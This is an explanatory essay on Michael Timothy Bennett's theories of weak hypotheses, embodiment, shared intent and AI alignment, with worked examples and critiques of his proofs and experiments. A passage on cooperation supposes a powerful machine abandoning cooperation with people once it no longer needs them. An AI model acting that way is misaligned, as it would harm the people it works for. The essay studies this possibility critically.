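# Michael Timothy Bennett on weakness, embodiment and AI alignment

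## The 2023 argument that the weakest hypothesis is best

Michael Timothy Bennett is an Australian computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis at the Australian National University. He works on the theory of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can adapt to almost any task. His central claim is that when several hypotheses fit the data equally well, a learner should choose the one that rules out least, whether or not it is the simplest. Part of his work bears on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. He concludes that nobody can measure a machine's intelligence apart from the body that runs it. He also holds that people and machines will understand each other's intentions only if they share enough of what they can represent and feel, and that some well-known arguments about superintelligence are overstated because they rest on an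 idealised agent without a body. These conclusions draw on a formal theory of learning whose main theorem he published in 2023.

The theory challenges Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. Simplicity is hard to measure directly, so computer scientists usually write each hypothesis in a fixed language and count the one with the shortest description as the simplest. A short description of data compresses it, and many researchers treat the ability to compress as a proxy for intelligence.

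AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an extreme version of this idea. It considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of perfect intelligence. However, its optimality depends on which machine interprets the programs. Bennett starts instead from enactivism, the view that cognition arises in the interaction between an organism and its surroundings rather than inside a separate mind. In his theory, what a learner can think depends on what its body can register and do.

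### Vocabulary, statements and policies

Bennett settled on the wording of his formalism in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024). The formalism begins with the states the world could be in, and a fact is the set of states in which it holds. A body, whether animal or computer, can register or bring about only a finite set of facts, called its *vocabulary*. Bennett's thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), gives the example of a NAND gate, a basic component of digital circuits whose output is on unless both inputs are on. The gate's vocabulary holds three facts: A (the first input is on), B (the second input is on) and C (the output is on).

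A *statement* is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold at once. {A, C} is a statement, but {A, B, C} is not, because a working gate never has all three on. Counting the empty set, the gate has seven statements. The *extension* of a statement, written E, is the set of all statements that contain it, including itself. The extension of {A} has three members, {A}, {A, B} and {A, C}, while the extension of {A, B} has only one. The size of a statement's extension is its *weakness*. The empty statement, which asserts nothing, is the weakest, with all seven statements in its extension.

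A *task* pairs a set of inputs with the correct outputs. Inputs and outputs are all statements, and each output contains an input and fills in what it left open. Suppose the gate's output should be on whenever its first input is on. The task's input is then {A}, the possible outputs are the three statements in its extension, and the only correct one is {A, C}. A *policy* is a statement that restricts the choice among outputs. Bennett calls a policy correct if it leaves exactly the correct outputs, meaning that the intersection of the inputs' extension and the policy's extension equals the set of correct outputs. Both {C} and {A, C} pass this test.

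A larger task, with {B} as a second input and {B, C} as a second correct output, shows what generalising means. The original task is a *child* of this *parent* task, the part that the learner has already seen. The policy {C} generalises because it is also correct for the parent, but {A, C} does not because it excludes {B, C}. Here the weaker policy is also the shorter one, so a follower of Ockham would have chosen it too. The dispute is about cases where the weaker policy is not the shorter one.

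### The theorem and its counterexample

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, set out to prove that choosing the weakest correct policy is both sufficient and necessary for the best chance of generalising from child to parent. Let E be the policy's extension and U the set of statements that lie outside the known task, because they complete none of its inputs. If all tasks are equally likely, he argues, the policy's chance of generalising is

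2^|E ∩ U| / 2^|U|

The formula comes from counting subsets of U. All correct policies agree on the known task, so they can differ only within U. Each subset of U is one way the parent might add correct outputs, which gives 2^|U| possibilities. A policy covers the 2^|E ∩ U| subsets that lie inside its extension. Since the policies agree everywhere else, the one with the largest extension also has the largest share of U. For necessity, Bennett adds that a policy cannot contain all the parent's correct outputs if its extension has fewer statements than there are such outputs. He sums up the result as a rival to Ockham's razor: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

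To show that a short hypothesis is not always a weak one, Bennett gives an example of a language with six statements and a task with the inputs {a, b} and {e, b}.

| No. | Statement | Completes an input | Correct output | Contains {z} | Contains {j, k} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b, c, d, j, k, z} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | {e, b, c, d, k} | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | {a, f, c, d, j} | no | – | no | no |
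| 4 | {e, b, g, d, j, k, z} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | {a, f, c, h, j, k} | no | – | no | yes |
| 6 | {e, f, g, h, j, k} | no | – | no | yes |

The policies {z} and {j, k} both pick out statements 1 and 4 from the three available outputs, so both are correct. Statements 3, 5 and 6 make up U. The extension of {j, k} includes two of them, which gives it a chance of 2²/2³, or 4/8. The extension of {z} includes none, so its chance is 1/8. Choosing the policy with the shorter description would nevertheless select {z}, because it has one element and {j, k} has two.

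The example has a flaw. Bennett lists {z} and {j, k} as the only correct policies, but {j} is correct too, because it occurs in every statement except number 2 and so also leaves exactly 1 and 4. It is as short as {z} and weaker than {j, k}, so the weakest policy in this task is also one of the shortest. Adding {a, d} as a third input fixes the example. Statement 3 then becomes an available but incorrect output, which rules out {j} and leaves {j, k} as the weakest correct policy and {z} as the shortest. (The fix also requires treating the six statements as the whole language, although the definitions would admit all their subsets.) Bennett's general point that a short policy need not be weak still holds.

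### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett tested the two rules on binary addition and multiplication in the same 2023 paper. He took the sixteen possible four-bit inputs and appended the four-bit answer to each, which gave sixteen correct eight-bit strings. He then deleted one bit position from every string, and the task was to restore it. The vocabulary allowed any propositional logic expression about the eight bits, built from "not", "and" and "or". In each trial, a program received between 4 and 14 of the sixteen strings and searched for the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them. A policy generalised if it reproduced all sixteen strings and no others. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer trials for larger numbers because those took longer.

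| Operation | Examples seen | Rate, weakest | Rate, shortest | Average share recovered, weakest | Average share recovered, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 | .10 | .75 | .48 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 | .13 | .91 | .69 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 | .24 | .98 | .91 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 | .01 | .74 | .58 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 | .08 | .86 | .78 |
| Multiplication | 14 | .46 | .21 | .96 | .93 |

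Weakness did better in every row. Bennett's figure of 110 to 500% is the first rate divided by the second, so the true improvement runs from 10% to 400%. Bennett nonetheless called it a "110 - 500% improvement" in 2024 and again in *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (2025), a two-page summary of his thesis. Both ends of the range are uncertain. The low end, .11 against .10, is well within the margin of error. The high end compares .05 with .01, which over at most 256 trials means roughly thirteen successes against three. The results with fourteen examples are more reliable. With that many examples, weak policies succeeded nearly three times as often in addition and about twice as often in multiplication.

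In the addition task, weakness helped more as the number of examples grew. The ratio of the two rates was 1.1 with six examples, 2.1 with ten and 2.8 with fourteen. One might expect the reverse, because Bennett measures intelligence by how few examples a learner needs. In the multiplication task the ratio fell from 5 to about 2, but the first figure is too noisy to establish a trend. The gaps in the average share of correct strings recovered were largest at six examples, but that measure ignores any wrong strings a policy lets through, so it favours permissive policies almost by construction.

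### Containing the right outputs or matching them

A more serious problem is that the theorem's proof uses a looser standard of correctness than Bennett's definition. By that definition, which his experiments apply, a correct policy permits exactly the correct outputs. In the proof, a policy counts as correct for every parent task whose new correct outputs fall inside the policy's extension, even if the policy also permits outputs that are wrong for that task.

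If the parent in the six-statement example adds the input {f, h}, which statements 5 and 6 complete, there are four possible parents, because both statements, only 5, only 6, or neither might be correct. The count includes all four for {j, k}, but by the definition {j, k} is correct only for the parent in which both statements are correct. {z} is also correct for one parent, the one in which neither statement is correct.

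The tie holds beyond this example. Once the parent's inputs are fixed, each policy leaves exactly one set of outputs, so it is correct for exactly one of the tasks with those inputs. Every policy that fits the child therefore fits the same number of parents. If all tasks are equally likely and correctness means an exact match, weakness gives no advantage. One could exclude tasks that have an unanswerable input, on the grounds that they are not really tasks. This would remove {z} here, but policies that leave at least one output for every input would still tie.

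Bennett has revised the proof, though for a somewhat different reason. In *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) credit the AI researcher Nora Belrose with noticing that the original proof miscounted tasks, which they call a "significant error". Their appendix gives a corrected version, which Bennett repeats in the thesis. The new proof counts tasks with the same correct outputs as one, on the ground that they amount to one goal pursued in different circumstances.

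This brings the old formula back, but a policy can be correct for one member of a group and wrong for another. For example, two tasks can have the same correct outputs, 1, 4 and 5, but different new inputs. If the new input is {a, h}, which only statement 5 completes, the policy {j, k} is correct. If it is {f, h}, the policy also lets through statement 6, so it is wrong. The revised proof depends on the claim that a policy that is correct for a parent is correct for all its children. The second task is a counterexample, because it can be a child of a task in which 1, 4, 5 and 6 are all correct and for which {j, k} is a correct policy. The groups also need not be equally likely, even if all tasks are.

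*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett 2026) states a more careful theorem. By then Bennett had renamed weakness "freedom" because people disliked the old word. In each new situation, a non-empty set of required outputs is drawn at random, and a policy passes if it permits all of them. Among policies that fit what the learner has already seen, the chance of passing is exactly proportional to weakness. Bennett says that this test "does not penalise extra unseen outputs", and that drawing the required outputs differently can reverse the ranking. A policy that permits everything in new situations always passes. A machine guided by such a policy would always have an acceptable action available in an unfamiliar situation, but nothing in the theorem would stop it from taking an unacceptable one.

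### Are all tasks equally likely?

The theorem also requires a uniform distribution over tasks. In his thesis, Bennett defends this as the neutral choice: "Anything else is an unnecessary assumption." In his view, the world determines only what exists and what does not, and otherwise favours no goal over another.

The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, start from a similar assumption but show that no learning rule predicts unseen cases better than any other when results are averaged over every way those cases could turn out. Bennett's formula seems to escape this result only because of the lenient count. Under exact matching the policies tie, much as one would expect from the theorems.

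Weak policies probably did better at arithmetic because addition and multiplication are not typical of all possible tasks. They follow rules, whereas most ways of labelling strings as correct or incorrect follow none. The experiments are evidence that weakness suits two regular tasks written in propositional logic, but they cannot confirm a claim about the average over all tasks. Bennett allows that another rule for choosing policies may do better on hand-picked pairs of child and parent tasks.

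Defenders of simplicity also make assumptions, but not always the one Bennett attacks. One defence, from Bayesian statistics, is that a model flexible enough to fit almost any data must spread its probability thinly, so it gives less to the data that occurred. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces this "automatic razor" through the physicist David MacKay's work on neural networks, and treats the effect as well established. The effect would count against weak policies if the examples were random draws from everything a policy permits. But in Bennett's setting the inputs are given and all correct policies permit the same outputs for them, so the data cannot favour one correct policy over another in this way.

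Another defence, which the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg makes, is that a preference for simplicity can be a good means to reliable learning, without claiming that the truth is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his argument, but finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points to a limit of such arguments. Classical learning theory supports simplicity in whole classes of models, but the paper reports finding no comparable result for individual models, whose simplicity depends on the language that describes them.

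Bennett argues that with a vocabulary of every possible fact, a single fact could express any policy, so length would be uninformative. Real vocabularies are finite, and he suggests that evolution and engineers favour those in which versatile policies have short expressions. Short policies then tend to generalise because they tend to be weak. This plausibly explains why Ockham's razor works in practice, though his argument for it is informal. But weakness also depends on the vocabulary. Adding or removing facts changes the size of every extension and what it means for all tasks to be equally likely. This isn't a problem for Bennett, since the vocabulary represents a body, but it does mean that "weakest" is defined only relative to a body, just as "shortest" is defined only relative to a language.

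### From toy problems to neural networks

Strings of eight bits are much simpler than the data used in modern machine learning. In a 2024 comment, Gabriel Simmons asked whether a framework with a single class of correct outputs could handle problems with several classes. Bennett replies that an extra fact in the vocabulary can mark the class, a remedy he credits to Simmons. In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, a 2026 paper, he applies the argument to neural networks. Networks tend to generalise better when small changes to their weights barely affect the error, a property called flatness. Bennett points out that rescaling the weights can make such a network look far more sensitive without changing any predictions, and concludes that flatness cannot be the cause of good generalisation.

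In the paper on freedom, Bennett reports two experiments on small networks. Both use Explorative Modeling, a training method in which the network generates several candidate outputs for each example and learns only from the closest. The first experiment consisted of 144 training runs with twelve possible outputs. Increasing the number of candidates led networks to keep more outputs in use, and with enough candidates, networks trained under one of the two conditions used all twelve.

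The second experiment comes closer to testing the 2023 claim. For each of thirty artificial problems, Bennett trained sixteen networks on data in which some outputs were much more common than others, and saved each network at three points in its training. He then picked the version with the best validation score out of the 48, and a weak version from among those within 3% of that score. He tested both with all outputs equally common. Given eight attempts, the weak network hit the target 39% of the time, compared with 32% for the network with the best validation score, and it did better in 29 of the thirty problems.

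Bennett designed this test around a shift that rewards variety, and his selection rule, unlike the validation rule, could examine unlabelled inputs from the test setting. Most of the weak networks had also trained with twice as many candidates per example. When he compared only networks with the same number of candidates and the same length of training, the advantage shrank from about seven percentage points to 0.6 but stayed positive in all thirty problems. He recommends that an independent replication fix both settings in advance. A third experiment, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, was still in progress in August 2026.

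## Shared intent as a condition of alignment, 2021–2023

Two years before he published the theorem about weak policies, Bennett used weakness to explain how a machine might learn what people mean. He developed the argument with Yoshihiro Maruyama, also of the Australian National University. They hold that behaviour alone does not reveal an intention, because many goals could explain the same act. An observer uses its own goals to choose among these explanations, so it will guess correctly only if the other party's goals are similar. This matters for alignment because a machine that misreads people cannot reliably do what they intend, and people cannot predict the behaviour of a machine they misread.

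### The mirror symbol hypothesis

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, start by distinguishing a mimic from an agent that grasps the purpose of a task. One could define chess by listing every legal game or by stating the rules. An agent that has learned the rules can judge positions it has never seen, which a mimic that has only learned games from the list cannot do. Bennett and Maruyama identify the purpose of a task with the weakest rules that account for the examples, and they define an agent's intent as the purpose it pursues as a goal.

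Their theory of language follows from this. An agent learns what a sound means because the sound helps it predict something relevant to its goals. A hungry agent learns that a dinner bell means food, but an agent that never needed to eat would have no reason to notice the bell.

Later that year, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) applied the theory to ethics in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Their proposed machine would observe which decisions people consider ethical, infer the weakest rule that explains those judgements, and include the rule in every goal it pursued. Since people leave many of their reasons unspoken, the machine would also have to work out what they feel and want.

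The *mirror symbol hypothesis* is their account of how it could do so. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it, and some researchers suspect that they contribute to empathy. Bennett and Maruyama propose that learned symbols would behave similarly. The symbol for pain would apply both when the agent was in pain and when it saw someone else in pain. Seeing another person in pain would therefore remind the agent of its own pain, and from that it would infer that the person wants the pain to stop.

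For this to work, the agent needs something like pain, so Bennett and Maruyama suggest giving it objective functions (the scores a learning system tries to maximise) that approximate human pain, pleasure and hunger. They concede that these would be very difficult to build, and that a machine without such feelings could still learn something from watching how people react, as long as those reactions were somewhat relevant to its own objectives.

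The two papers contain no experiment on empathy, and the biology behind the analogy is still unsettled. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), which looks for similar patterns in artificial neural networks, acknowledges that open scientific questions prevent a complete link between mirror neurons and ethics. The hypothesis could hold without mirror neurons, since it requires only one symbol for an agent's own experiences and those of others. But such a symbol would only let the agent recognise another's pain, without making it care.

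### Dogs, aliens and compression

*Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task* (Bennett, 2021) extends the account to whole languages. Bennett imagines an artificial agent with a dog's body and needs, living among dogs. It learns that a bell means food and that a growl means pain may follow. Then it works out that it can growl at a smaller dog and take that dog's food. Bennett also says that an observer whose own goals cannot explain another agent's behavior should try out different goals until one fits, and so simulate a creature unlike itself. This is a large concession, because such an observer does not need to share the other agent's goals.

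A companion paper, *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (Bennett, 2021), is more pessimistic. The Fermi paradox is that alien life seems likely, yet nobody has found any. The paper suggests that alien signals might reach us without our noticing. People attend to what matters for human needs, so they might filter out a signal that serves quite different ones. The signal might also be so compressed that it looks like noise, because perfect compression removes every pattern that a listener without the decoder could use.

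In 2021 Bennett thought that the most general solution to a task was probably among the most compressed, which would make a superintelligent machine's reasons as hard to read as a compressed signal. He concluded that controlling the machine might require giving it human-like compulsions and even deliberately limiting its intelligence.

The part about compression is weak. Bennett's later work separates generality from short description, so a machine could generalise well without compressing its reasons. Short descriptions are also not always harder to understand. The rules of chess, for example, are far easier to follow than a list of all legal games. The part about unfamiliar needs does not depend on compression, and Bennett made it the core of his 2023 paper.

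### Grice's account of meaning and Bennett's version

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that what a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends that

1. the audience come to believe it,
2. the audience recognise this intention, and
3. the audience come to believe it because they recognise the intention.

Suppose a host wants the guests to go home. If the host secretly sets the clock forward, the guests may believe that it is late, but the host has not told them so, because the trick works only if they don't notice the intention. If the host points at the clock and raises an eyebrow, the guests understand because they see what the host is trying to do.

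Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, rebuilds this account from the formalism of tasks. An organism has a vocabulary, a stock of past experiences and a set of symbols. Each symbol is a task, whose inputs serve as signs and whose policies determine how the organism responds to them. The organism also has feelings, which give rise to preferences, and these assign every symbol a score. It infers another organism's intent in four steps:

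1. It notices occasions on which the other's decisions changed its own.
2. It collects the goals that would explain those occasions, meaning those that share a correct policy with them. Call this set G.
3. It keeps the goals in G to which its own preferences, n, give the highest score. Call this set K.
4. It picks the weakest goal in K.

In symbols, with E(g) for the extension of a goal g, the inferred goal is

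argmax |E(g)| over g in K, where K = argmax n(g) over g in G

The observer ranks goals by preference first and uses weakness only to break ties. A goal it scores at 9 beats one it scores at 8, however much weaker the second is. Bennett's theorem treats all tasks as equally likely, but here he drops that assumption, arguing that members of a species tend to want similar things.

A speaker then means something by an action if it intends the listener to interpret the situation with a roughly equivalent symbol, and to do so because the listener recognises that intention. Two symbols are roughly equivalent if both organisms attach similar feelings, experiences and preferences to them. Bennett lists five conditions for understanding:

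- The organisms can affect one another.
- They have similar feelings.
- They have similar experiences.
- They have similar preferences as a result, which lead each to infer the other's intent correctly.
- They are "reasonably performant", which roughly means competent enough to get by under natural selection.

The claim about alignment follows from these conditions. If engineers gave a machine feelings but got their balance wrong, it might mean what it said and still be partly or wholly incomprehensible to people. They would attribute the wrong goals to it, or several unrelated goals, or fail to notice that an agent was acting.

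Bennett says it must be possible to measure the similarity of two symbols and to set a threshold for how similar they must be, but he offers neither a measure nor a threshold. In 2021 he and Maruyama had set a low standard, observing that people communicate well enough with dogs. The formula doesn't strictly require similarity. An observer can first guess a goal from its own preferences, and further observations should eliminate goals that no longer fit. The zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out that a honeybee's dance shows other bees where to find food, although people have little in common with bees. Bennett could reply that people also need food, which made that goal easy to guess. Even so, patient observation can make up for some differences in feeling, but only if the observer has a way to express the right goal.

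### Two vocabularies that partly overlap

Bennett's strongest claim is that an organism cannot represent another's intent, and so cannot understand it, if its vocabulary contains nothing like the contents of the other's. The following example of two partly overlapping vocabularies is not Bennett's. A person shares a house with a machine that controls a lamp.

| Fact | In the person's vocabulary | In the machine's vocabulary |
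|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on, or off | yes | yes |
| The room is warm, or cold | yes | yes |
| The person has a headache, or does not | yes | no |
| The power grid has a surplus, or does not | no | yes |

Suppose that each vocabulary also includes any rule that combines its own facts, such as "the lamp is on exactly when the room is warm". The machine turns the lamp on exactly when the grid has a surplus. For two weeks, surpluses occur only on warm, sunny afternoons. The person concludes that the machine turns the lamp on when the room is warm, which fits every observation. Then a windy night produces a surplus while the room is cold, and the lamp comes on. The person's best remaining rule is that the lamp is on when the room is warm and may be on or off when it is cold. The machine's behaviour now looks partly random to the person, although it has followed one simple rule throughout.

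Similarly, the machine can record each occasion when the person turns the lamp off during a headache, but it cannot form the goal of avoiding light when one's head hurts.

Neither gap has to be permanent. The person could buy a meter that shows the state of the grid, which would extend their vocabulary because Bennett counts an organism's local environment as part of what determines it. The person could say "I have a headache" each time they have one, and the machine could learn to treat the sound as a sign of a fact it cannot detect. Bennett's conclusion therefore holds only for goals that leave no trace in anything the two sides share. People build AI systems and train many of them on human writing, so a complete lack of overlap seems unlikely. Partial overlap is the more realistic danger, because a wrong explanation can fit the evidence for a long time before it fails.

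### Why understanding need not lead to cooperation

Understanding would not be enough for alignment even if all five conditions held. In Bennett's account, an organism infers another's intent in order to plan ahead, and then to manipulate the other for its own benefit. If both do this, each has to account for the other's attempts at manipulation. Bennett compares this situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but both lose if both cheat. Each can still deceive the other, but cooperation may benefit them more if each can infer the other's intent and expects cooperation in return. Over many encounters, cooperation produces shared signals and eventually language.

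This reasoning is much less reassuring when one side is far more powerful. Suppose a player earns 3 points a round from mutual cooperation, 5 from cheating a cooperator, and 1 in every round after cooperation has broken down. If the other player never forgives a cheat, cooperating is the better choice when the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%. For a stronger player that would still earn 2.5 points a round after a breakdown, the chance must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 80%. A player that would earn more than 3 without its partner has no reason to cooperate, however often they meet. A machine that could get what it wanted without human help would be in this last position, even if it understood people perfectly.

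Bennett could answer that human feelings do not follow advantage so closely. He attributes them to natural selection, which he calls "alignment by genetic algorithm", and people sometimes help those who can never repay them. A machine with the same feelings might do the same. But people's safety would then depend on which feelings the machine had, and ordinary human feelings also include greed and a desire for power. Shared feelings can even cause conflict. Two hungry animals may understand each other very well and still fight over a meal, and Bennett notes that dogs may hunt together while competing for a mate.

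Understanding a goal also does not give anyone a reason to adopt it. A fraudster, for example, has to know what the victim wants. Bennett and Maruyama's ethical machine avoids this problem only because its designers build what it learns about ethics into its goals. The proposal thus assumes that designers can already give a machine a lasting goal, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

### Do language models mean what they say?

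Bennett also used his account to judge the language models of the time. In 2021 he and Maruyama cited OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before. It solved x + 4 = 10 correctly but gave 50000 as the answer to x + 40000 = 100000, which they took as proof that it only mimicked arithmetic. In the 2023 paper Bennett repeated that language models could imitate arithmetic without understanding it, and suggested that they failed to learn weak representations. He had asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about a little-known person with several jobs and hobbies, and its answer treated that person as several people with the same name. He also argued that language models have no feelings to drive them, and so "do not mean anything at all".

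Bennett's complaint about arithmetic is now out of date. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A proof checker tests every step, so text that merely resembles mathematics would fail. These results don't address Bennett's other complaint about competence, that language models need too much training data.

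The proofs also don't show whether their producer meant anything by them. A formal proof is valid either way, because the rules of the proof language determine what each line states. Mathematics may be the field where a reader least needs to know what the writer intended.

Philosophers disagree about whether the ordinary sentences that language models produce have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they do not. The sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or sports equipment, and in their view only the speaker's intention settles which. They extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages. They conclude that the output of a system without suitable intentions is meaningless.

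Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that a sentence can have a meaning that its speaker never intended. They imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who carries out a test at four has followed the message, even though the doctor intended no such instruction. Chatbot sentences can likewise be true or false, and critics who accuse a chatbot of inventing quotations rely on this. However, Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, partly because training rewards them for producing particular texts, not for conveying particular ideas. Their argument undermines the claim that the outputs are meaningless, but it does little to challenge Bennett's claim about what the models themselves mean.

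Lederman and Mahowald (2024) pose a more direct challenge in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They show how a model's sentences could inherit meaning from the human writing in its training data, much as a photocopy does from the original. But models can also invent names for new things, and those names can't get their reference from earlier text. One solution is *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this view, a language model could have intentions without being conscious.

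The dispute with Bennett is about whether intentions require feelings. His position is not entirely consistent. He defines intent as a goal that guides decisions, and he allows that reward functions could simulate feelings for anyone unconcerned with conscious experience. Developers already use rewards to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer. Bennett would need to explain why those rewards don't count as simulated feelings. He might argue that they shape the model during training but do not drive it during a conversation.

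Models without human-like feelings can pick up some of what people intend. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages whose senders wanted either recognition or an evaluation, such as a message sharing a finished project. A simple classifier could tell which the sender wanted from the internal activity of all six models tested. This is evidence against a strict reading of Bennett's conditions, but the distinctions are narrow, and having information that a classifier can extract may not amount to understanding. Three of the six models also did not act on this information by default, and responded to the message's literal wording instead.

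## The 2023–2024 case against AIXI-based arguments about superintelligence

In 2023, Bennett examined how capable a machine could become by considering AIXI, an idealised agent that favours simple explanations of its observations. Theorists had treated AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence. Bennett argued that claims about its performance are meaningless unless they specify the machine that interprets its programs, and he concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be less dangerous than some researchers expect.

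### How a reference machine can mislead AIXI

AIXI favours worlds that a short program can simulate, but a program's length depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer on which it would run. The choice of machine matters little for prediction alone, because any of these computers can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee when it must act.

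In their main example, they take any computable strategy, such as always pressing the same button, and design a reference machine on which one strange world has a very short program. That world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the strategy, but after any departure the reward is zero forever. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent expects the strategy to earn 0.05 on average, and it assigns the strange world a 99% probability. Departing from the strategy is then worth at most about 0.01, even if every other world would give a perfect reward. So the agent keeps pressing the button. It never discovers its mistake, because the strange world looks like a normal one until the agent departs from the strategy.

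Such a machine can differ only slightly from an ordinary one. In this example, any program for the ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the strange one. That difference would hardly affect a predictor, but it can determine everything AIXI does.

Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter proved that if the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that for some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

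AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter attribute its failure to a lack of exploration. They describe a modified agent that explores more and, whichever machine it uses, on average approaches the best reward still available to it. To do this, the agent must try actions it expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

### From AIXI to computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, saw a wider problem behind this result. He writes the performance of an artificial mind as

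f3(f2(f1))

where f1 is the software, f2 is the interpreter that runs it, and f3 is the world, including the body, in which the agent pursues its goals. The same software does different things under different interpreters, so he considers any claim about f1 alone subjective. He calls the habit of making such claims *computational dualism*, after René Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland. In Bennett's comparison, software takes the place of the mind and the interpreter that of the gland. He would rather study f2(f3(f1)), in which the laws of nature are the interpreter and the mind is part of the world they govern.

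The step from Leike and Hutter's theorem to this thesis is only an analogy. Their reference machine is part of AIXI's definition, not the hardware that runs it, and determines which worlds the agent initially considers likely. Two computers running the same AIXI program, including the same reference machine, would behave alike. Moving a misled agent to new hardware would therefore not help it, but changing its software to make it explore more would.

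In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett also overstates the result by reporting that any claim about AIXI's performance is "entirely subjective". Leike and Hutter used that phrase only for the intelligence measure and the kind of optimality based on it.

Bennett is right that a program has no definite effect until someone specifies what runs it and what its outputs control. But engineers can specify both, and then claims about the whole system can be true or false.

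### The utility of intelligence and its upper bound

Bennett instead compares learners relative to an *abstraction layer*, the language of statements that a vocabulary makes possible. A laptop can serve as one, and so can the parts of an animal's body and surroundings through which it thinks. He uses his theorem about weak policies to argue that, within a fixed layer, a learner that always chooses the weakest correct policy is as intelligent as the layer allows. The problems with that theorem therefore also affect this argument.

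To compare layers, Bennett defines the *utility of intelligence* for a task as

max (|E(π)| − |O|)

where π ranges over the correct policies, E(π) is a policy's extension and O is the set of correct outputs. Every correct policy permits at least the correct outputs, so utility measures how far the weakest one extends beyond them. Take the NAND gate whose output should be on whenever its first input is on. The weakest correct policy, {C}, has three statements in its extension, and there is one correct output, so the utility is 2.

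Bennett's proposed upper bound on intelligence is the weakest correct policy in the vocabulary with the highest utility. He argues that utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every possible fact, so nothing people could build would reach the bound. A world with only 300 states has 2³⁰⁰ possible facts, or about 10⁹⁰. He adds that a very large vocabulary could make learning intractable, so designers should look for high utility in a small vocabulary.

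However, higher utility does not always mean greater ability. Suppose we add a fact D to the gate's vocabulary: a lamp in another room is on. The lamp has no bearing on which outputs are correct. Every statement about the gate can now occur with or without D, so the extension of {C} grows from three statements to six, the number of correct outputs grows from one to two, and utility doubles to 4. Yet the best policy is still {C}, and the learner is no better at the task. Bennett acknowledges that utility can rise without any change in the weakest policies. A world with infinitely many states poses a worse problem. With every fact available, |E(π)| and |O| are both infinite, so their difference has no definite value.

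### Is complexity an artefact of abstraction?

Bennett bases his argument that length would be uninformative in an unlimited vocabulary on Proposition 1 of *Is Complexity an Illusion?*. A statement made of several facts is true in the states where all of them hold, and that set of states is itself a fact. By Proposition 1, the statement and this single fact have the same extension. Bennett concludes from this that complexity exists only relative to an abstraction layer.

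The proof fails under Bennett's own definition of extension. One counterexample uses a world with four states and two facts from elsewhere in the paper. Fact a holds in states 1, 2 and 4, and fact b holds in states 1, 3 and 4. A third fact, f, holds exactly where a and b both hold, in states 1 and 4, so the statements {a, b} and {f} are true in the same states. But a statement's extension consists of the statements that contain it. Since {f} contains neither a nor b, it belongs to its own extension but not to that of {a, b}.

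With all sixteen facts in the vocabulary, the extension of {f} contains 248 statements and that of {a, b} contains 124. In general, among statements that are true in the same states, each additional fact halves the extension, so the shorter statement is always the weaker one. This is close to the opposite of what Bennett wanted to show.

Defining a statement's extension to include every statement that implies it would repair the proof, because {a, b} and {f} would then have the same extension. Bennett keeps the original definition in the latest version of *Computational Dualism*, and changing it would mean recalculating weakness throughout the theory.

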